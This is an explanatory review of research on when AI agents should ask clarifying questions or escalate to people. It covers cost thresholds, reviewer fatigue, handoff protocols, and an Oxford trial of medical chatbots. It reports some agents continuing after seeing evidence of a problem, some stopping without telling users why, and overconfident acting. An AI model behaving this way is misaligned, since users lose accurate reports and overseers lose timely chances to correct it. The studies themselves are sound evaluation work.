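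AM-Bench does not show whether an agent that asks more would also pester people whose requests were complete. The best evidence on that comes from Liu and colleagues' paired tasks, half of which call for action and half for restraint. The tasks that all 17 models passed made up 36% of the action tasks but only 9% of the restraint tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 91.7% of the action tasks and held back correctly on 43.6% of the restraint tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model better at restraint (79.0%) than at action (76.5%).

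Their results also support the observation that agents can notice a problem without acting on it. Some of the problems could be found only with the agent's own tools, and in 74% of the failures on these, the agent had already received the evidence and carried on. The models were also not reliably more careful when a mistake would change real records. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that only called for a report. In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent did no harm but never told the user that it had stopped or why.

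### When an answer still helps

In HiL-Bench, agents can discover that information is missing only after they start work, and by then an answer may come too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy PwC, measured the effect of timing by preventing agents from asking and supplying the missing fact after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of steps that a fully informed agent needed. The study covered 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks, two of them from Scale, with up to four models and more than 6,000 runs.

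The reasoning is that an agent cannot undo work it has already committed to. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact, learning that fact at time t is worth at most 1 − C(t) times what it was worth at the start. For example, if an agent has based 30% of its work on a wrong guess, the correct answer is worth at most 70% of its initial value. Clarifying a misunderstood goal should lose value quickly because the goal affects nearly every step, while a missing input, such as which file to read, affects only the steps that use it.

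Results on a set of short tool-use tasks are consistent with this. Agents that never learned the true goal had a pass@3 of 0.40. Those that learned it a tenth of the way through reached 0.78, almost as high as agents that knew it from the start. Those that learned it 30% of the way through reached 0.50, and from 70% onwards the answer made no difference. Supplying a missing input helped less, but the benefit declined more slowly. Pass@3 was 0.46 when agents received the input at the earliest point tested and 0.36 when they received it halfway through, compared with 0.33 when they never received it.

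The paper's abstract goes further and claims that an answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. The results support this only in some cases. In the code repair tasks, agents that got an answer 90% of the way through did better than agents that got none, for every type of missing information (0.71 against 0.46 for goals). On the third benchmark, agents failed so often even with complete instructions that timing made little visible difference. The groups are also small, and the striking result for goals comes from only 18 combinations of task and model.

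In a separate part of the study, three models had a tool for asking questions, and each ran 100 sessions on incomplete versions of seven tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, which is late for a question about the goal. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is an odd label because every session had something missing, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 did benefit less from asking, completing 3% of sessions successfully compared with Claude's 11%.

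HiL-Bench finds that agents cannot detect most gaps in their information until they have explored the task. An agent can still ask early if it reads first, asks next, and makes changes only after it has an answer. For example, a support agent can look up both of a customer's open orders, without altering either, before asking which one to cancel.

### Questions that people can answer

The human in HiL-Bench knows every answer and replies at once, but real users often don't know the answer. To study which questions people could plausibly answer, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), at Carnegie Mellon University, removed information from 500 reports of software problems. A model wrote questions about each shortened report before a coding agent began work, and GPT-5 played the user, with access to the original. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the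 answer. This is a rough measure of what people could answer, because they know things they never wrote down.

The answerable questions were mostly about things a user can see or copy, such as an error message or the version of Python on their machine. The unanswerable ones tended to be about the program's internals, such as the order in which its components run. As the number of questions grew, the agent's success levelled off while the share of answerable questions fell.

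The group then trained a small model called CLARITI to ask questions that were new, specific to the report, answerable and likely to matter. On 250 shortened reports, the coding agent solved 22.4% with no questions and 41.6% when given the full original reports. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per report, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked 3.0. The difference in success is three reports, which is negligible, but CLARITI asked about 40% fewer questions.

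When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a version without the reward for answerability, success dropped to 24.4%. That model still asked 2.5 questions per report, so nearly all of them were wasted. Unanswerable questions may do harm by filling the agent's context with material it can't use.

### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3 32B, on HiL-Bench using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The model received 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved point. At the end of each attempt, it received a bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained on 120 tasks of one type and tested on 30 unseen tasks of each type. Precision, recall and pass rates all rose. Training only on database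 tasks also somewhat improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa.

The paper concludes that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. But the model may partly have learned that there is always something to ask, since every task in training and testing contained blockers. The reward also favors asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final bonus, or 0.55 in total, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. A question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. Testing the model on tasks without blockers as well would separate the two explanations.

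*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a question by whether it would change the outcome. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that land at different times, asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking when they need to arrive would. To measure a question's value, the method stops an interaction at some point, runs the rest several times with the question and without it, and subtracts the average result without the question from the average with it. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks only when the prediction is above zero. The agent trains at the same time, and the values have to be measured again as it improves because it may no longer need a question that used to help.

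With Qwen3 4B, a small model, this raised the score on a travel planning test from 26.7% to 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the strongest rival method. On IN3, which mixes complete and incomplete instructions, the trained agent judged correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of cases, up from 65.7%. An agent that asked indiscriminately would do badly on that measure, because asking about a complete instruction counts as an error. The trained agent recovered only 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, so recognising that a request needs a question is evidently easier than getting all the missing details. A variant that steered training towards the most informative questions, instead of the most useful ones, did worse than unguided training in two of six settings.

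This study used simulated users too. Training also requires replaying the same conversation many times with the same hidden goal. That is hardly possible with a live person, who may change their mind or give instructions in pieces.

### The cost of being asked

One view is that a good agent should infer what it needs or look it up. People delegate work so that they don't have to think about it, and an agent that keeps asking questions defeats that purpose.

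HiL-Bench excludes every gap that an agent could fill by searching or by a sensible guess, so it cannot show how often the remaining gaps occur in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues assert, without a count, that almost all real engineering problems are underspecified, but many underspecified requests have an obvious reading. None of these studies measured a real person's time or patience. CLARITI's results do show that an agent can ask fewer questions without doing worse work.

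The objection is a weak defense of how agents behave now, though. An agent can look things up first and still ask, and in HiL-Bench, looking things up first made Claude Opus 4.6 much better at finding what to ask. Agents already infer missing information, and this mostly fails when only a person can supply it. For example, an agent can't learn from the shop's records which of two orders a customer has in mind.

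If answering a question takes someone a minute and a wrong guess would cause them an hour of rework, the agent should ask whenever its guess has more than a one in sixty chance of being wrong, provided the answer would settle the matter. This is a simple form of the cost rule for escalation. If the person could undo the wrong guess in a minute or less, the agent should guess.

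## An experiment on when models act and when they escalate

When an agent could hand a whole decision to a person instead of asking a question, it can still weigh the burden of interrupting that person against the harm of guessing wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) turned that comparison into a rule and tested how closely eight language models follow it. The models differed widely in how readily they escalated, and neither their size nor their developer predicted the differences.

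### The cost rule

Suppose an agent has worked out what to do and has a chance p of being right. If it escalates, a person has to spend time on the case, at a review cost of c_l. If it acts, a correct action costs nothing and a wrong one costs c_w, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. The agent should act only if that is no more than the cost of a review:

(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

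The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, whether the amounts are in cents or thousands of dollars. If an error costs no more than a review, the agent should never escalate.

Suppose a shop pays $5 for a clerk to review a refund and loses $20 on a wrong one. Acting without review costs less on average only if the agent's chance of being right is above a threshold of 1 − 5/20, or 75%. An agent that reports 80% confidence therefore pays the refund. But if it is right only 65% of the time in such cases, acting has an expected cost of 0.35 × $20 = $7, when escalating would have cost $5. Underconfidence wastes money too. An agent that is right 90% of the time but reports only 70% confidence spends $5 on a review when acting would have cost $2 on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and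 Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction.

The rule gets harder to apply as errors get more expensive. If a wrong action costs $1,000 and a review still costs $5, the threshold is 99.5%, and it would take about 600 cases without an error to show that an agent had reached it. A company in that position would do better to list the actions that always need a person than to rely on a confidence score to distinguish 99% from 99.6%.

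### Eight models and a stated accuracy

The experiment used four datasets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas involving a self-driving car, served as a check.

Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a sentence about how accurate a simple prediction would be, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan, and then made its prediction. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. Stating the accuracy let the researchers measure a model's caution separately from its opinion of its own ability.

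Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which models switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting varied widely. The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse to show how much more an error would have to cost than a review for each model's threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
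| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 or 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

Nobody told the models what an error or a review cost in these runs, so most of these thresholds would be right for some business. GPT-5-mini acted as if a mistake cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost 11 times as much. A shop that switched from one to the other to save money would unintentionally change its refund policy. Two models have thresholds above 100% because the thresholds come from a straight line fitted to each model's results, and for these two the line stays above a 50% escalation rate even at perfect accuracy.

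The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. Two models per family are weak evidence about the effect of size in general, but they do show that a buyer can't infer one model's caution from another in the same family. Most of the eight models are small or old by now, so today's leading models may have quite different thresholds. A single threshold also doesn't show how sharply a model switches between acting and escalating, and several models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly as accuracy increased.

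On the moral dilemmas, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, and stating the accuracy made little difference.

To estimate how accurate each model took itself to be, the researchers removed the sentence stating its accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of loan cases both without that sentence and when the stated accuracy was 90%, for example, they would infer that it put its own accuracy at 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. On average, GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated itself by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

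The method may exaggerate overconfidence, because a sentence about error rates could make a model more cautious even if it gives the model no new information. Still, the result fits the Princeton finding that agents' confidence is often a poor predictor of which tasks they will fail.

Confident mistakes are especially harmful because they reduce escalation where it would help. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, simulated an agent that could pass a task to a stronger agent. When 30% of the tasks it was going to fail looked like successes, the agent escalated in 37% of cases instead of 47%, and the share of correct final answers fell from 95.2% to 85.7%.

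### Teaching a model the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to make two of the models follow a cost ratio of 4, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They scored each model on how often it made the lower-cost choice.

With only the stated accuracy to go on, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly 62.0% of the time and GPT-5-mini 64.7%. This is a weak baseline because the scoring depended on the ratio between the penalties for a wrong answer and for escalating, which the models had not been told. Telling Qwen that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times that for escalating raised its score only to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length without knowing the ratio left it at 61.9%, because it predicted better but also escalated less. With both the ratio and longer reasoning, it reached 78.8%. GPT-5-mini scored 75.8% with the ratio, 73.2% with longer reasoning, and 87.1% with both. The reasoning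 runs covered only 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so the exact gains are uncertain, but both models clearly did best when they had both the ratio and longer reasoning.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, training it further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each example followed the same steps: read the accuracy in the prompt, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The fine-tuned model made the right choice 98.3% of the time on hotel bookings with costs given in dollars, and 100% of the time in every other test, including the film ratings, which it had not trained on.

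This result is modest. The prompt supplied the accuracy and the training supplied the formula, so the model only had to do a multiplication and a comparison, which one line of ordinary code could do. The model did learn to find the two numbers in differently worded prompts and to apply the procedure to a new subject, but the training did not help it know p, which is the difficult part of escalation.

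When the researchers removed the accuracy sentence, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it correctly in the arithmetic. Its score dropped to about 84%. That score overstates how well the model did, because it averages over cost ratios from 2 to 50, and at the extremes the exact accuracy hardly matters. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98% and almost every case should go to a person. At a ratio of 4, the invented figures mostly fell just above the threshold, and the model made the right choice only 48–68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

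Some businesses could supply the missing number themselves. A shop could log its agent's refund decisions and calculate how often the agent is right about each type of case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a version of this for content moderation, in which a second, trained model estimates how likely the language model's label is to be correct. The system escalates if the estimate falls below a threshold tuned on separate data, and it calculates the cost of review from reviewers' time and hourly pay. The language model doesn't have to estimate its own accuracy, and ordinary software can apply the cost rule.

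### When the expert is wrong or busy

The basic rule assumes that the human is always right and always available, and that consulting them is equally burdensome each time. The first assumption is built into the experiment, because a prediction about a loan, film or comment counts as correct if it matches what people decided. But another lender might have turned down the same applicant.

Shaikh's version of the rule does not assume that the expert is always right. If the expert is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, because the expert's mistakes cost as much as the agent's. The threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w. In the refund example, the threshold falls from 75% to 65% if the clerk is right 90% of the time. The overconfident agent that was right 65% of the time then loses nothing by acting, because acting and escalating both cost $7.

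The value of q also has to be measured on the cases that reach the expert, which are harder than average. Shaikh tested this on 257 programming tasks, with a small model as the agent and a larger one as the expert. The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the smaller one had failed. A human expert may not share a model's weaknesses to the same degree, so the figure doesn't transfer to people. But a company that measures its clerks on everyday cases will probably overestimate how much they help with escalated ones.

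The same test offers some evidence for escalating partway through a task. One policy handed a task over as soon as the small model's estimated chance of success dropped too low, on average 29% of the way through its answer. It reached about 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than a policy that always let the small model finish first. But early estimates are less informative, and at the start of an answer they were barely better than chance at telling successes from failures.

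Research on routing cases to experts, known as learning to defer, is older than language-model agents. It grew out of work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which Shaikh traces as far back as 1970. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), the founding papers, by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, trained the predictor and the routing rule together. This lets the predictor specialize in the cases that won't be sent to an expert. The rule in *Act or Escalate?* is simpler because it leaves the model unchanged and is used only to decide when to trust it.

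Later work accounted for how busy experts are. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take in a period such as a day, because a load that balances out over a month can still be too much on a given day. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) lets posts wait in a queue for human moderators. It weighs the risk of trusting the AI on a post against the delay that reviewing the post would cause for others.

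Saketos and colleagues apply this idea to language models. Their rule has the same form as the cost rule, but the cost of a review includes the extra waiting it causes. If a backlog adds $5 of delay to a $5 review, the refund threshold falls from 75% to 50%, so the agent should act on weaker evidence when the queue is long. This keeps the total cost down, but customers who write in on a busy day get more wrong decisions. If an action is hard to undo, it may be better to let the customer wait, unless the law limits the wait.

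In the KTH group's model, a system learns whether its answer was right only when it escalates. If its first few answers to some type of question happen to be right, it may stop escalating that type and never learn that it usually gets them wrong. The group's algorithm therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the system's accuracy and relaxes it as reviews come in.

The experiment tested the algorithm in simulations based on real model answers, including answers to medical multiple-choice questions. The confidence signal was how many of 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer. On the medical questions, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. Measured against the ideal policy, a system that treated the rate of agreement as the probability of being right lost 20 to 65 times as much on these questions as the best version of the algorithm. The simulated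 experts never made a mistake, so the results don't show what happens when reviewers get tired and make mistakes.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Human reviewers get tired, and their judgement can get worse as the number of cases grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation. Reviewers start trusting the system's output instead of forming their own view (automation bias), and after enough requests they approve by reflex (decision fatigue). Eventually they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

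*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of habituation in 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The 400 reviewers had each done at least ten. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

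Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they had no measure of code quality and concede that the agents may have improved. The drop in comments fits either explanation, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults also has less to comment on.

More direct evidence comes from people who use agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user may not have had enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever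 the script contains.

Reviewer fatigue complicates the cost rule, which treats each case separately. If each escalation makes the reviewer a little less careful, it lowers q for the others, and an agent that escalates every doubtful case may end up with worse decisions than one that escalates only the most doubtful half. Fatigue can also mislead a system that learns from its reviewers, because the system will count a tired reviewer's approval as evidence that it was right and escalate less in future. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises the same concern about tools that use past approvals to decide which permissions to grant.

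*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and preventing people from giving approvals they benefit from. A shop could also mix in cases with known answers to measure q directly.

### What a handoff should contain

The quality of the handoff affects the cost of a review and the reviewer's chance of getting it right. If a clerk has to reread the whole conversation and look up the order again, a $5 review might become a $15 one. The threshold for a $20 refund would then fall to 25%, and under the rule the agent would pay refunds even when they were more likely wrong than right.

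A usable handoff gives the reviewer the goal, the work done so far, the reason for escalating, the current state and the decision needed. The Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol, the proposed standard that also covers the case of the two orders, has a place for each of these. The example in the table is a customer who wants a refund for a scratched lamp.

| Part of the handoff | Example | Where the protocol records it |
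|---|---|---|
| Goal | The customer wants a $20 refund for a scratched lamp | The task record, which includes the original request |
| Work done | The agent found the order and compared her photo with the returns policy | The agent's outputs, linked to the tool calls behind them |
| Reason for escalating | The photo doesn't show whether the scratch happened in transit | A category such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on authority |
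| Current state | The shop has not paid anything and the customer is waiting in the chat | The task's status and whatever is blocking it |
| Decision needed | Pay, refuse or ask for a second photo | A question with fixed options and a default |

The reason for escalating is easy to leave out, but the clerk needs it to know where to look. If the evidence was insufficient, she should study the photo. If the agent only lacked authority, its work may be sound and need only her approval. A confidence score alone wouldn't distinguish between the two cases. She also needs to know the current state, or she may pay a refund that the agent has already paid.

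The protocol spreads this information over several kinds of record, so whoever designs the clerk's screen has to bring it together. They also have to decide how prominently to show the agent's recommendation, which could save time but might encourage automation bias.

*CHAP* also records what reviewers change and why, and can mark whether a reviewer replaced the agent's decision or only improved its wording. Over time, these records would help a shop estimate how often its agent is right, at least in the cases that people review. The protocol passes on an agent's stated confidence, but the operator has to check whether that confidence is reliable.

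So far, the protocol has had software tests but no published trial with people. Its developer, Brightbeam AI, has released two versions in different programming languages, and both pass the same set of tests. This is evidence that they follow the specification, but not that clerks decide faster or better with the protocol. The June 2026 draft lists comparative studies and a third, independent version as future work. It also says that structured review could encourage mechanical approval, and that the protocol does not protect against a person approving something without reading it.

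## A trial of chatbots as medical advisers to the public

When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom, the chatbot depends on that person to describe the case, and most people don't know which facts matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of chatbot advice at the University of Oxford. People who used a chatbot were no better at deciding what to do than people who used their usual sources, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. The models did better at both tasks when the researchers gave them the whole case directly.

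The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three it tested. Its scores are therefore out of date, but its transcripts still help explain how a person can end up without a correct answer that the model is able to give.

### Ten cases and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten short cases and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The cases ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

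The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and did not know which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two cases, which gave 600 answers per group. For each case, they had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

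| | Model given the whole case | People using a chatbot | People using their usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | below 34.5% | roughly 45% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | below 44.2% | about 43% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the paper's odds ratio, which put the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The 43% is the average for all participants, because the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Guessing would have scored 20%.

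In an online summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, including the serious ones that doctors call red flags, but not for deciding what to do, which matters more to someone wondering whether to call an ambulance.

The table's top row probably also exaggerates how much better the models did alone. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was right, which favours longer lists, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because each answer could give only one. GPT-4o alone chose correctly 64.7% of the time and Command R+ 55.5%, both significantly better than any group of chatbot users. Llama 3 alone chose correctly 48.8% of the time, which was not significantly better than the people using it. Even with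 all the facts, none of the three models chose correctly often enough to be a safe adviser.

### Where the right answer went missing

People usually included a relevant condition in their final answer only if the chatbot named it and they then adopted it. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with about 95% when the models had the whole case. So people often told the chatbot too little, or it misread what they told it. Fewer than 34.5% of the final answers included a relevant condition, so people used a correct suggestion at most about half the time.

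More of the correct answers were lost at this second step than at the first. If every participant had described the case perfectly and the chatbot had named a relevant condition 95% of the time, about 48% of final answers would have been right at the same rate of uptake, which is close to the control group's result. A chatbot that asked better questions would still have had to help people choose among its suggestions.

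People had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Telling a good suggestion from a bad one takes medical knowledge that they lacked.

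Doctors have this trouble too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model barely improved doctors' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

The researchers also read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the person's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked and sometimes unprompted. The paper does not report how often the chatbots asked. One participant given the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

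People limited the conversation in other ways. Several asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which left the chatbot little room to raise anything else. One person appears to have held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Two seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

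The chatbots also made mistakes of their own. Two of them focused on a single irrelevant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two conversations, the chatbot started with a correct answer but added wrong ones as the person gave more detail. Some people corrected the chatbot. In a case of kidney stone pain, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant led it to the right conclusion.

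Despite their poor results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical questions. A definition of failure that relies on users noticing it would therefore miss much of what went wrong in the trial.

### One headache, two sets of advice

Two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage case sent GPT-4o similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

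In a simpler version, someone writes only that they have a bad headache and that light hurts their eyes. This sounds like a migraine, and rest in a dark room is reasonable advice. If they add that the pain reached its worst within seconds, a brain bleed becomes a real possibility and they should call an ambulance. But someone who has never heard of this kind of bleed has no particular reason to mention how quickly the pain began.

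A doctor would ask this question, which is easy to answer and takes a few seconds. A missed bleed can kill, so the question is worth asking even when the person almost certainly has a migraine.

The two messages differed in a medically important way, so it is slightly unfair of Bean and colleagues to treat GPT-4o's replies as a sign that models respond inconsistently to nearly identical messages. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck needs urgent attention however it started.

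### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Even people who give all the details may spread them over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured how this affects a model's answers. They split 600 complete instructions from existing tests, including coding, database queries and arithmetic, into "shards" that each contain one piece of information. A simulated user started with the general request and then revealed at most one shard per message.

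In one of their examples, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives his speed and the target, and mentions the melting last. A model that answers before the last message will divide 60 by 20 and get three hours. It should then abandon that answer for five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

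The experiment tested 15 models on each instruction ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. When they received all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. Scores fell even though the split version gave the models an advantage, since they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

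A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it still can but less reliably. To tell these apart, Laban and Hayashi compared the ten scores for each instruction. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of those scores, roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

Suppose a model's average on ten instructions falls from 90% to 60%. If it now passes six instructions on every run and always fails the other four, its aptitude is 60% and its unreliability is zero. If it passes nine instructions in six or seven runs out of ten and always fails the tenth, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90%. The actual results were closer to the second pattern, with aptitude falling by 16% on average and unreliability more than doubling.

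This method rates models' ability generously. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten gets the same aptitude score as one that succeeds in all ten, so a drop from ten successes to two would count entirely as unreliability. Someone asking about a headache usually has one conversation, so the average matters more to them than the best run.

### Early answers that models fail to revise

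The paper's main explanation is that models fill the gaps with assumptions, answer too soon and then rely on those answers. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, models averaged 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that models answer early may differ from those they answer late.

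Answers also grew longer with each attempt on three of the four tasks that the researchers analysed for length, which suggests that models were patching old answers instead of starting again. Even correct final programs were 27% longer than correct programs written from a complete instruction.

A chatbot might settle on migraine after the first message and give too little weight to the headache's sudden onset when the user mentions it in the fourth. The Oxford transcripts contain no clear case of this. In the two conversations that got worse with more detail, the chatbot's first answer was correct, so the problem was not a bad first guess.

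The obvious fixes did little to help. Models that reason at length before answering did no better. Setting the temperature to zero made GPT-4o very consistent on complete instructions but left a gap of about 30 points between its good and bad runs on split ones. Even splitting an instruction into just two messages caused problems. A translation task was an exception, probably because a model can translate each new sentence without revising the earlier ones.

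Repeating the information helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 with split instructions, 76.6 when the user restated everything at the end, and 93.0 with the complete instruction from the start. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users who aren't making progress to ask the chatbot to consolidate what they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result. This advice is less useful to a patient than to someone whose code won't run, because the patient may have no way of knowing that the conversation has gone wrong.

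Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, give a different explanation for the drop. They argue that models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants, and they report a method that significantly reduces the drop. The benefit of restating everything only partly fits their account, because it recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost.

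### The same tests on newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The problem persists in newer models, but its size depends on the model and the task. The models that did best on complete instructions were not always the ones that held up best when instructions came in pieces. In 977 of 2,989 model-instruction pairings, the result was clearly worse when the instruction was split. Some of those cases are due to chance, and the count leaves out pairings in which the split version did better.

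The researchers also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the damage. They replaced each reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were and had the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance on earlier answers seems to explain a small part of the problem on average, although deleting every reply also removes any useful work in them.

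A single reply sometimes changed how a conversation turned out. In 237 conversations that had gone badly, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and let the conversation continue from there. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations, though most replacements made no difference. Each conversation had about six attempts, so a few of these improvements may be due to chance.

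*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) found the same pattern in questions that require several linked facts, whether or not the model could search for documents. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than a Gemma model when the whole question came at once, but the two were level when it came in pieces.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2, so the newer model's lead shrank by about half. Each follow-up is a new question and may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than the split instructions. Still, it suggests that a chatbot's score on opening questions is a poor predictor of how well it will do in the rest of a medical conversation.

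### Simulated patients are too easy to help

Most of these experiments rely on simulated users, as do τ-bench and many tests of clarifying questions in coding. The Oxford trial is valuable partly because it checked simulated users against real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. GPT-4o went through each case ten times with each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations.

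The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the real participants on both. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, so the result hardly changed with a simulated patient but fell with a real person.

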